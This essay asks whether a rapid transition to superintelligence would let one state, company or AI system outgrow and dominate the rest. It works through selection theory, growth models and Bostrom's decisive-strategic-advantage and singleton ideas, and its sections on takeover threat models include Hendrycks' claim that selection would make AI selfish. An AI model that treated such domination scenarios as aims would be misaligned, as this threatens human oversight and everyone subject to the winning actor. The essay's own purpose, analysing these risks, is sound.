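# Would a rapid transition to superintelligence select for the fittest actors and leave others behind?

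## What it would mean for a technological transition to select the fittest

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some people expect it to arrive quickly and think this would work like natural selection, with a few states, companies or AI systems ending up with nearly everything and the rest losing their place. This claim uses Darwin's vocabulary but draws at least as much on economics and strategy, and "fittest" and "left behind" can mean rather different things in it.

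Suppose that one of two rival countries or companies gets AI good enough to do much of its research for it. The other might catch up, since technologies often spread through sale, copying, theft or independent rediscovery, a process economists call diffusion. It might keep growing, but more slowly than the leader, until it is rich by today's standards and too small to have a say in anything. Or it might disappear, as a company does when it closes or a state does when it loses its independence. "Survival of the fittest" usually brings disappearance to mind, but a good part of the argument depends on slow growth beside a faster rival, which is easier to miss.

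### When selection happens

Selection is a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some variants persist or grow faster than others and pass on their traits. The most common list of conditions for it comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ from one another, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and how much parents contribute to later generations is correlated with how much their offspring do.

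Genes are not on the list. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work just as well, and that populations, species or whole communities can take the place of individuals. He was much less sure how often selection acts on units other than the individual, writing that biologists had plenty of theory about it but almost no direct verification.

The list has since needed some correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, noted that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Only the trait has to be inherited. In a contest over AI, the trait might be a company's readiness to hand decisions to software, or a government's tolerance for risk.

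Scarcity is not a condition either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster. Godfrey-Smith has a similar case with numbers. Type A splits in two every day and type B every second day, so the daily growth factors are $\lambda_A = 2$ and $\lambda_B = \sqrt{2}$, and the ratio between the types after $t$ days is

$$\frac{A_t}{B_t}=\frac{A_0}{B_0}\left(\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}\right)^t$$

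If the population starts with one of each, after ten days there are 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. Type B has grown thirty-two-fold but fallen from half the population to 3% of it, even though nobody took anything from it. This model is harder to apply to countries because both rates in the formula are constants. Unlike a type B bacterium, a country can sometimes learn to grow faster by observing a faster-growing one.

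Among the actors in an AI transition, which are the states, companies, AI systems and groups acting as one whose share of resources can grow or shrink, states fit the conditions for natural selection worst. They differ, and some do better than others, but they seldom have offspring. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, count empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection because they grow at different rates without any clear event of reproduction. The nearest biological case is what Godfrey-Smith calls culling, in which the mix of types changes without reproduction because one type dies off faster than another. He treats culling as a part of natural selection that is not enough on its own. There are also only about two hundred states, and far fewer with any prospect of leading in AI, so one war or one bad government could decide the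 result.

Companies fit Lewontin's conditions better. There are many of them, founders model new ones on old ones, and losses force some to close. AI systems look like the best fit, since developers can copy a model exactly, build new versions from old ones, and see some versions win far more users than others. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the conditions and that selection would therefore make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but deny that much follows. So far, people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Techniques also move freely between rival systems, which mixes their lines of descent and leaves fewer differences for selection to act on.

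They are right on the narrow point, but Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and ordinary consumer products meet them too. Meeting them is a reason to expect a population to change in some way, but not, by itself, to expect a particular kind of winner or any casualties.

### Elimination, imitation and redesign

Two firms each hold half of a market. Firm A has automated 80% of its work and firm B 20%, so the average, weighted by market share, is 50%. A year later the average is 74%. Perhaps A took customers from B and now has 90% of the market, while neither firm changed how it works. Or perhaps the shares stayed where they were and B copied A until it had automated 68%. Both stories give exactly 74%, and the average alone cannot separate them. To do that one has to follow the individual firms. Write $s_i$ for a firm's market share, $z_i$ for its level of automation, and a prime for the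 later value:

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i (s_i'-s_i)\,z_i+\sum_i s_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)$$

The first sum is the change that comes from some firms growing at the expense of others, and the second is the change that comes from firms changing themselves. When A takes B's customers, all 24 points fall in the first sum. When B copies A, they all fall in the second.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian began with firms that have no foresight. Firms survive if they make profits and fail if they make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Suppose wages rise and no firm adjusts its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive and the average firm comes to use less labour.

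Alchian then reintroduced imitation. Nobody can work out the best course under uncertainty, so firms copy what visibly successful firms have in common, and some copy badly and discover something new by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Imitation is how a business practice reproduces, and it is also how a firm can avoid failing when a rival does better. A practice can therefore spread through an entire economy without any company closing. Similarly, if every state ended up using the leader's AI methods, those methods would have been selected, but the states that copied them would not necessarily have been selected against. A follower's prospects depend on its copying lag, which is the time it needs to reach the leader's current level, and on whether it can survive that long in second place.

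Redesign is different again, because somebody with foresight picks the result. Engineers, owners or legislators can alter the actor or the rules that determine which actors do well. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek animals, so they killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. That fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions and produces roughly the opposite of what selection in the wild would. Boudry and Friederich also say that this is not much comfort by itself, because other breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs.

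With states, the processes tend to be mixed. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes what may happen to a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Rivals may overtake or invade it, but its people may also emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, or the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. If all states ended up resembling the leader, an observer who saw only that result could not tell whether invasion had eliminated the failing states or borrowed technology and reform had rescued them.

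### What the losers lose, and what the winners prove

A year earlier, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had distinguished two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the winners gradually obtain the losers' resources, until the losers run out and die off. In the second, the losers survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a shrinking share of the population and control a shrinking share of its wealth. The first is absolute displacement and the second is relative displacement. Bostrom's losers are beings who keep consciousness and leisure while their competitors give up one or both, but the distinction applies equally well to countries and companies.

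He doubted that the actors who fell behind would lose only in relative terms. Competitors who had become immensely powerful might rob the others, or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. He thought the loss would be enormous even if property rights were perfectly secure, because the faster growers would take all the resources that nobody yet owned. But he conceded that a group that shrinks everyone else's share can still leave them better off if it adds enough to the total.

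A falling share matters more for power than for living standards. A household's standard of living depends mostly on what the household itself has, so growth that makes everyone richer can ease poverty even where shares fall. A country's ability to defend itself depends on how its resources compare with its rivals', so a state whose economy has grown tenfold may be less safe than before if its neighbour's has grown a thousandfold.

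Fitness here means only how fast a variant gains share in a given environment. In Bostrom's example, a pathogen that killed all mammals would have proved fitter than they were, but no one would have to call its victory good. Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules replicate. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Taxes and laws can similarly change how fast companies grow relative to one another. Bostrom objected to describing such measures as help for the weak and unfit, because the way a society is set up partly defines who is fit in it.

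Survival is also not very good evidence of fitness. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing through luck alone. A company that has lasted a century might have survived the same way. Even firms that win on merit only have to be better than their actual competitors, like the fastest runner in a race where everybody loafs. Alchian's survivors therefore need not maximise profits, although mainstream economists came to value his paper as a defence of the idea that firms do, as *One analogy can hide another* (2009) recounts. If the transition to superintelligence happens once, with a handful of contenders, it will be very hard to rule out luck as the reason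 the winners won.

### Four claims in one

With these distinctions in place, the idea that a fast transition would select the fittest comes apart into four claims:

1. Leads widen. An actor that gets ahead in AI pulls further ahead, faster than the others can copy it.
2. Those who fall behind lose their place, absolutely or relatively.
3. The traits that win are ones that most people would not want to win, such as ruthlessness or indifference to safety.
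4. Nothing can stop the process, whether agreements, laws or coalitions of the weaker actors.

Any of these can be true without the others. The leading AI developers could pull further ahead of their rivals while every country that buys their products grows richer. A decent actor could displace all the others. Bad traits could spread through imitation without anyone being displaced.

The most extreme outcome is usually described in Bostrom's terms, as one actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this as a lead in technology or other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the situation, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, so an actor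 could ruin everyone's prospects without having this advantage. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7*, a post by KatjaGrace (2014) for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His comment shows how much the argument depends on speed, though it is not a worked-out model.

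A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It can fend off any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include world governments, such as a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a moral code that enforces itself.

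Bostrom argued that only a singleton could keep selection in check over the long run, because a state that restrains itself alone will lose ground to states that do not. But a winner-take-all contest, in which a small lead brings nearly the whole prize, could itself produce a singleton if the leader used its advantage to keep everyone else from catching up. There would then be no population at the top level, and so no selection there. The winner's character would reflect one contest, and perhaps a good deal of luck, instead of many rounds of competition. Boudry and Friederich make a related point about scenarios in which one AI system improves itself to superintelligence very fast. These may be dangerous, but blind selection for selfishness is not the main source of the danger. The forecast that one actor takes everything therefore competes with the forecast that endless competition erodes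 good values, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

No transition to superintelligence has been completed, so all the evidence is indirect. Growth models derive outcomes from assumptions about how fast leaders improve and followers copy, and they are only as good as those assumptions. The same is true of selection theory, which models traits, and game theory, which models the incentive to race. History has cases of peoples and firms that fell behind in a technological transition, but the technology was slower and all the actors were human. Experiments and strategy games put people or AI systems into artificial contests, and surveys collect experts' guesses. The most direct observations concern how long AI developers have kept their leads, whether gaps between the countries and firms that use AI are widening, and whether agreements and rules have restrained competitors.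 But all of these observations involve AI that falls short of superintelligence, and the patterns they show may not hold once AI reaches that level.

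## Growth models: when a lead widens and when followers keep up

The claim that leads widen is the easiest of the four to model, because it is mostly about how fast each side grows. Growth models usually track output, the total value of what an economy produces in a year, so the actors here are mainly countries.

Take two countries whose outputs grow at constant rates $g_1$ and $g_2$. The first country's share of their combined output, $s$, changes according to

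$$\frac{ds}{dt}=s(1-s)(g_1-g_2)$$

The difference between the growth rates determines who gains share and how quickly. If two countries start level and one grows continuously at 30% a year while the other grows at 20%, the faster one has 99% of their combined total after about 46 years. At 300% and 200%, this takes about 4.6 years. If both grow at 300%, their shares stay the same, and at 310% and 300%, reaching 99% again takes about 46 years. These figures, like the other unsourced worked examples, are illustrative arithmetic, not forecasts.

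So fast growth by itself does not leave anyone behind. Something has to make the leader grow faster than the others, and something has to stop the others from catching up.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives one reason a leader might grow faster. In this essay, the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything without attacking anybody. He starts from AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, and assumes that machines take over physical labour too. An economy today cannot quickly turn its output into more workers. After AGI it could, because output would pay for chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots.

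Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises over time. He illustrates it with a hyperbolic curve:

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $t$ is time in years and $k$ is a constant. A country's growth rate is $k$ times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. With $k = 0.004$ and starting outputs of 25 and 20, the leader initially grows at 10% a year and the follower at 8%.

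| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| 9 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 9.9 | 2,500 | 96 | 96% |

In year 10 the formula makes the leader's output infinite, so some limit would have to take over before then.

The follower in this example is on the same curve as the leader and stays exactly two and a half years behind, but those years come to represent more and more output. The output gap therefore widens even though the follower isn't mismanaging anything. Davidson gives a similar example. At today's 3% growth, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times larger.

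How soon this happens depends on how strongly growth responds to size. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the more general form $dY/dt \propto Y^c$, in which the growth rate rises with output whenever $c$ is greater than 1. Davidson's curve has $c = 2$, which is steep. With $c = 1.25$ and the same start, the leader's share is only 57% in year 9 and does not reach 78% until about year 34, so the follower has a generation to respond.

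### Trade, and machines that others make

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, starting with trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the hyperbolic curve should apply to trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it acted alone, everyone else could form a bloc with three times its output, and on this curve that bloc would grow three times as fast. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

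He replies that the US might well pass half through its lead in AI, and that the US and its allies already have. The second claim holds only narrowly. By his figures, the US has 25%, the EU 15%, Japan 4%, the UK 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. That totals 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone stayed out.

For the US by itself, Davidson draws on Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. He writes that a similar increase would put the US at about 70%. He multiplies the odds rather than the share, since eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is 1 to 3, and eight times that is 8 to 3, which gives the US about 73% of world output.

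Whether we multiply a country's share of world output or its odds hardly matters for a country as small as Britain was, since its share rose by a factor of 8 and its odds by a factor of 8.6, but it matters a great deal for the US. Multiplying the odds makes more sense, because unequal growth changes the ratio between two outputs. But the inference still assumes that an economy with a quarter of world output can outgrow everyone else by as large a factor as an economy with a hundredth of it. Adding the seven percentage points that Britain gained would instead put the US at 32%. Britain is also only one case, and its rise took four centuries, so 70% is more a possible outcome than an estimate.

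The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chips are the clearest example, since their production is spread across the world. If the US cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print circuits on silicon. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive. But he argues that if a sudden end to trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third, a US that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could then outgrow the rest, or use the threat of doing so to get a favourable trade deal. It could also cut its ties gradually, which he thinks more likely.

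The reply works only if all countries lose about the same share of their output. If a US with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the rest of the world lost half, the US share would fall to 50%. Recovery time depends on when the loss occurs. On the hyperbolic curve, a country that loses two-thirds of its output needs 20 years to recover if it was growing at 10% a year, but about ten weeks if it was growing at 1,000%. Davidson's remark that dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth therefore makes sense late in the process but not at the beginning.

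### How far behind a copier is

Davidson finds his third objection, technological diffusion, fairly convincing. The leader has to discover new technology, while a follower can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. If the follower is $L$ years behind on the same exponential path, with growth rate $g$, the leader's output is larger by a factor of

$$e^{gL}$$

How far ahead the leader is depends on the growth rate multiplied by the lag. At 3% growth, a lag of ten years makes the leader 1.35 times larger than the follower. At 100% growth, a lag of half a year makes it 1.65 times larger, and a lag of three years makes it 20 times larger. If growth rose from 3% to 100% while the lag shrank from ten years to a little under four months, the leader would still be only 1.35 times larger. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate rises without limit, so any fixed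 lag eventually becomes decisive and followers can keep up only by copying faster and faster.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a related comparison between the leader's lead and the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A project that is six months ahead would finish a one-week takeoff before anyone else started, but would be only a twentieth of the way through a ten-year takeoff when the next project began. *Superintelligence 6*, another post for the online reading group on the book, reports that Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely because AI would eventually do most of the work of improving AI, and that work would probably get easier. The post disputes this argument. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom also believed that the leader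 could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a fast takeoff.

Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, expect growth to involve so many actors that nobody gets far ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise a growth model Hanson published in 2001, in which machines start with the jobs they do best and eventually take most of the others. Output grows at 4.3% a year before this shift and then at roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he put at 40%. Such a model describes an economy speeding up as a whole. If every country can buy the same improving computers, they all speed up together, and by the share equation none falls behind.

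Against this view, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could pull ahead even in a gradual, widely shared transition. Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He inferred that if everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

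Critics had told Kokotajlo that such a project would need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered that it would only need to keep secrets, because a project that used everyone's public discoveries and hoarded its own would know more than any rival. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with technology, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

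In his scenario, the leader's margin narrows to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well below the 30 years he relies on.

He later found a worse problem and retracted a key step. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is one year behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the leader's number of secret ideas triples, the leader is 300 ideas ahead, but its rival now gains 1,000 a year and is less than four months behind.

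Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents public discoveries. In his example, a leading project that makes 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from outside would find it very hard to keep a lead of years. He adds that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, though he gives no calculation for that figure.

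With the correction, a lot depends on how much the leader shares with everyone else. Kokotajlo later disagreed with Davidson about this in a reply to Davidson's essay, arguing that ordinary copying happens at human speed and so would matter little in an economy moving 100 times faster. He also expected leaks and spying to fall once AIs replace human researchers, because no people would know the secrets any more, a foreign government could not plant a human spy among AIs in a data centre, and AIs would be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

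Davidson agreed about spies but thought that most technology spreads because companies sell products and publish results. He asked why AI that makes inventing 100 times faster would not also make copying 100 times faster. They were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind a country whose engineers had no comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of one that could buy the leader's AI or use a rival model a few months older. Davidson then granted that if AI were improving itself very rapidly, reverse engineering might not be able to close a six-month gap. He still expected followers to get nearly equal AI once the burst of improvement ended, perhaps with years of factory-building still to come.

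Davidson's case for diffusion seems stronger as long as companies are selling their products. He points out in the Forethought essay that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can train another on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. He also expects AI companies to look abroad for business, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. An American AI system might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany.

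To stop this, a government would have to forbid its companies many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts that the US is coordinated enough to do so, and thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks such a ban is more likely if a small group seizes power in the leading country, or if the US and its allies set out to exclude authoritarian states, as export controls on AI chips already do to some extent. He concludes that the leading country likely could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, and he does not know whether it would make that effort.

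### Making a lead permanent

His last objection is that the winners might turn on each other. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or that AI might help them make promises they cannot break. He puts more weight on two other possibilities, that a common ideology holds the bloc together or that the bloc is a single country whose government can prevent a split. The single-country case is more convincing, since many revolutionary movements have turned on their own members despite sharing an ideology.

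A lead in output may also be temporary. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them the others can catch up. Davidson responds that the leader could use its lead to take energy in space, which would not run out so soon. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, its share would not rise, but the others could no longer catch up by copying its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take 99% of the energy. That would require some advantage in arriving first, and the other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

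An actor that produced 99% of world output might still be unable to dominate the others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the US can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted he had overlooked this, but thought a large enough technological lead would eventually let the leader disable such weapons. That is possible, but it goes well beyond what growth models cover.

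A single company would have a harder time than a country, although Davidson calls the idea "strikingly plausible". He imagines that a company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable models, and so supplies nearly all of the world's cognitive work. The company then has to acquire more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has, before a rival catches up. If it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months left, its capital must double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

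Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that speed, $1 trillion grows to about $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. He therefore bet against the company, but he later added a note saying that the race should start later, once AI has finished rapidly improving its own software. By then, AI might design machines that multiply much faster. A company can also refuse sales that would help its rivals more easily than a country can. But it could succeed only if governments stood by while it gained the industrial base of a military power.

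### Whether growth will explode at all

Most of this assumes that growth will become many times faster than it is now, and economists disagree about whether it will. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios ranging from about 0.12% growth a year from AI, based on Daron Acemoglu's estimate, to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of 30% a year or more.

The theoretical case for the high end is better than one might expect. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where $A$ is productivity and $K$ is capital, which now includes AI workers. Productivity grows with investment in research but gets harder to improve as it rises:

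$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{-\phi}I_A^{\lambda}$$

Here $I_A$ is research investment, $\lambda$ measures how well extra investment pays off, and $\phi$ how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi}+\beta>1$$

One estimate of $\lambda/\phi$ for the US economy is about 0.32. If doubling capital doubles output, $\beta = 1$ and the sum $\lambda/\phi + \beta$ is 1.32. Any $\beta$ above 0.68 would be enough to bring the sum above 1.

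They also show that growth could exceed 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive", without any technological progress. That would take AI workers that cost about $15,000 each to build and an economy that invests about a fifth of its output. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn that this means applying growth models far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also derives infinite output in finite time from a model in which firms accumulate data along with capital.

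All of these results require AI to replace people in nearly every task, which many economists doubt. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed a 2021 report by Davidson on explosive growth, called 30% growth "very unlikely", mainly because of bottlenecks. As people get better at producing something, its price falls, and they spend more of their money on whatever is still hard to produce. This is why farming has shrunk to a couple of percent of the economy, even though one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town much faster. Research has bottlenecks too, and an AI with a new theory of physics might have to wait years for a bigger particle collider to test it.

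Jones also questioned the argument that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. The ratio depends on how close to zero ancient growth was, which nobody knows well. He wrote that growth of 30% a year would make people 1,000 times richer after 25 years (the correct figure is about 700), and that the owners and workers of every industry that became obsolete would try to block the change.

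Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. He added that the world could get much richer without inventing much, since average income would rise a hundredfold if everyone consumed what people who spend $1 million a year do now. This second argument is only partly convincing. Robots might replace the human time that rich people buy, but they cannot supply the land in good locations that rich people also buy.

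*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns the bottleneck argument into a model fitted to US data. Jones, a Stanford economist, calculates that infinitely plentiful software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of the economy and other tasks would still hold production back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". He also warns that weak links may bring the dangers forward, since an AI that excels only at software could still do great harm by hacking a virology lab.

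The predictions from this work are modest. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then and thinks Jones and Tonetti assume too late a date for automation. The timing of automation is probably the main disagreement, because both sides accept that growth takes off once few weak links are left.

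The same problem could slow AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress speeds itself up. For this to happen, AI has to become both cheaper to run, so that the number of automated researchers keeps growing, and more capable, so that human researchers do not hold progress back. If research effort yields too little of either kind of progress, growth slows. A leader that has automated 90% of its research may therefore have a smaller lead than it appears to.

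Economists generally don't expect AI to change growth dramatically. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. Even assuming extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the experts expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). But in that case they also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the wealth, the highest share since 1939.

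Countries' shares of world output can also shift without explosive growth. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 13% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, it would have more than half after 11 years. At 3.5% against 2.5%, it would need 110 years. The economists' doubts therefore count heavily against a sudden takeover through growth, but much less against a slow loss of position by countries that adopt AI late. They also have little bearing on whether an AI system could gain a decisive advantage before it shows up in the statistics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects something like this, with ordinary growth of about 5% a year until everybody dies.

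### What a runaway lead would take

For one actor to outgrow all the others, most of the following would have to hold:

1. The leader grows faster than the rest of the world taken together, for long enough. To go from half of world output to 99%, the difference in growth rates multiplied by the number of years has to reach about 4.6.
2. Copying does not speed up as much as growth does, so that the growth rate multiplied by the lag keeps rising.
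3. The leader makes a large part of its discoveries itself and keeps them secret, and its rivals cannot buy or build AI nearly as good.
4. The leader and its partners have more than half of world output, or the others fail to trade with one another and pool their research.
5. The leader can do without foreign chip machines, factories and raw materials, or can buy them without giving away most of the gains.
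6. Machines can do nearly all the tasks that hold back production and research, including the physical ones.
7. The leader's companies forgo sales that would help followers catch up, whether by choice or because their government makes them.
8. The lead lasts until the leader has secured something that others cannot copy, such as most of the energy in the solar system.
9. Nobody uses force to stop it.

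A fast enough takeoff would make several of these conditions easier to meet. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, for instance, the leader would have to keep its secrets for only that week, and its rivals would have very little time to form a bloc.

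## Arguments about which traits and values competition would favour

A growth model can show one country outgrowing all the others without describing what that country is like. Whether competition would favour actors that most people would not want to win is a separate question, and so far people have mostly tried to answer it by argument. The worry that it would is older than today's AI, and the arguments are usually about individual minds or AI systems.

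### Minds that outsource themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that evolution's past progress from simple replicators to creatures with minds and culture does not guarantee that its future course will be good. He suggested that this progress may have been luck, since only planets where it happened would have anyone to observe it. He described two ways life could keep getting more complex and intelligent while losing everything that people value in it.

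The first scenario involves uploads, which are human minds run as software after a detailed brain scan. Competitive uploads start buying mental work from specialists. An upload has little reason to be good at arithmetic if it can rent a module that does it better. It can also rent modules for language and eventually even for decisions about its own life. Competition favours modules built to a common standard, because they work together more easily and so earn more. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to more efficient competitors.

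The most efficient combinations of modules might not be conscious. Bostrom imagined a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as they were the right kind of machines.

In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but spend their lives on repetitive drudgery because humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete.

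Bostrom thought that the survival of love and art through a great deal of past competition was poor evidence that they would survive in future. He argued that present-day humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium because their desires evolved in a different environment from the one they live in now. Hardly any men donate to sperm banks as often as they could, although doing so would give them more descendants, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Such habits can last for a while because human generations are long. Uploads and AIs, however, could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double within days. No economy could grow that fast for long, so average income would fall towards subsistence and leave nothing to spend on activities that bring no competitive advantage.

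He also considered whether play and art might survive as costly signals, just as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads could also show their qualities by hiring an auditor to inspect their minds directly, much as borrowers show banks their financial statements rather than their expensive watches.

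If competition leads this way, Bostrom saw two possible remedies. People could stop fitness-maximising variants from arising, or change the environment so that it favours the traits they value.

He thought the first would fail. Error-correcting codes could eliminate copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or combine modules in new ways, and preventing all of that would require a society in which nothing changes. It would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and their copies would come to dominate even if no new variant appeared.

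The remaining option is to change which traits are fit. Banning outsourcing would be costly, since it is often the most efficient way to do things, so Bostrom preferred to tax it and subsidise minds that keep the valued traits. He didn't expect a free market to achieve this. Even if everybody wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each person would be better off leaving the expense to others. A single state that introduced the tax would become less competitive than its rivals, and it might abandon the policy as soon as it foresaw this. Bostrom therefore thought that only a singleton could control evolution.

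This is less drastic than it sounds, because almost anything able to restrain competition everywhere would be a singleton by his definition. The argument therefore supports some kind of worldwide coordination but doesn't show that this requires a world government. It also doesn't establish how much growth a state would lose by adopting the protective policies, and a state that lost very little could keep them for a long time.

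Bostrom himself argued that less efficient agents could survive unrestrained competition if they were useful to the winning side when it needed allies. When two species compete for the same resources, the less efficient one usually dies out. But people and uploads can form alliances, and in a general war over resources the efficient agents need not all end up on one side. Coalitions would compete for undecided agents, and some of the less efficient ones would join the side that eventually won. If minds could bind themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others inspect and adjust their motives, the victors could not discard these allies afterwards. Such a permanent alliance would be a singleton, and Bostrom regarded this as a wasteful, dangerous and roundabout way to reach one.

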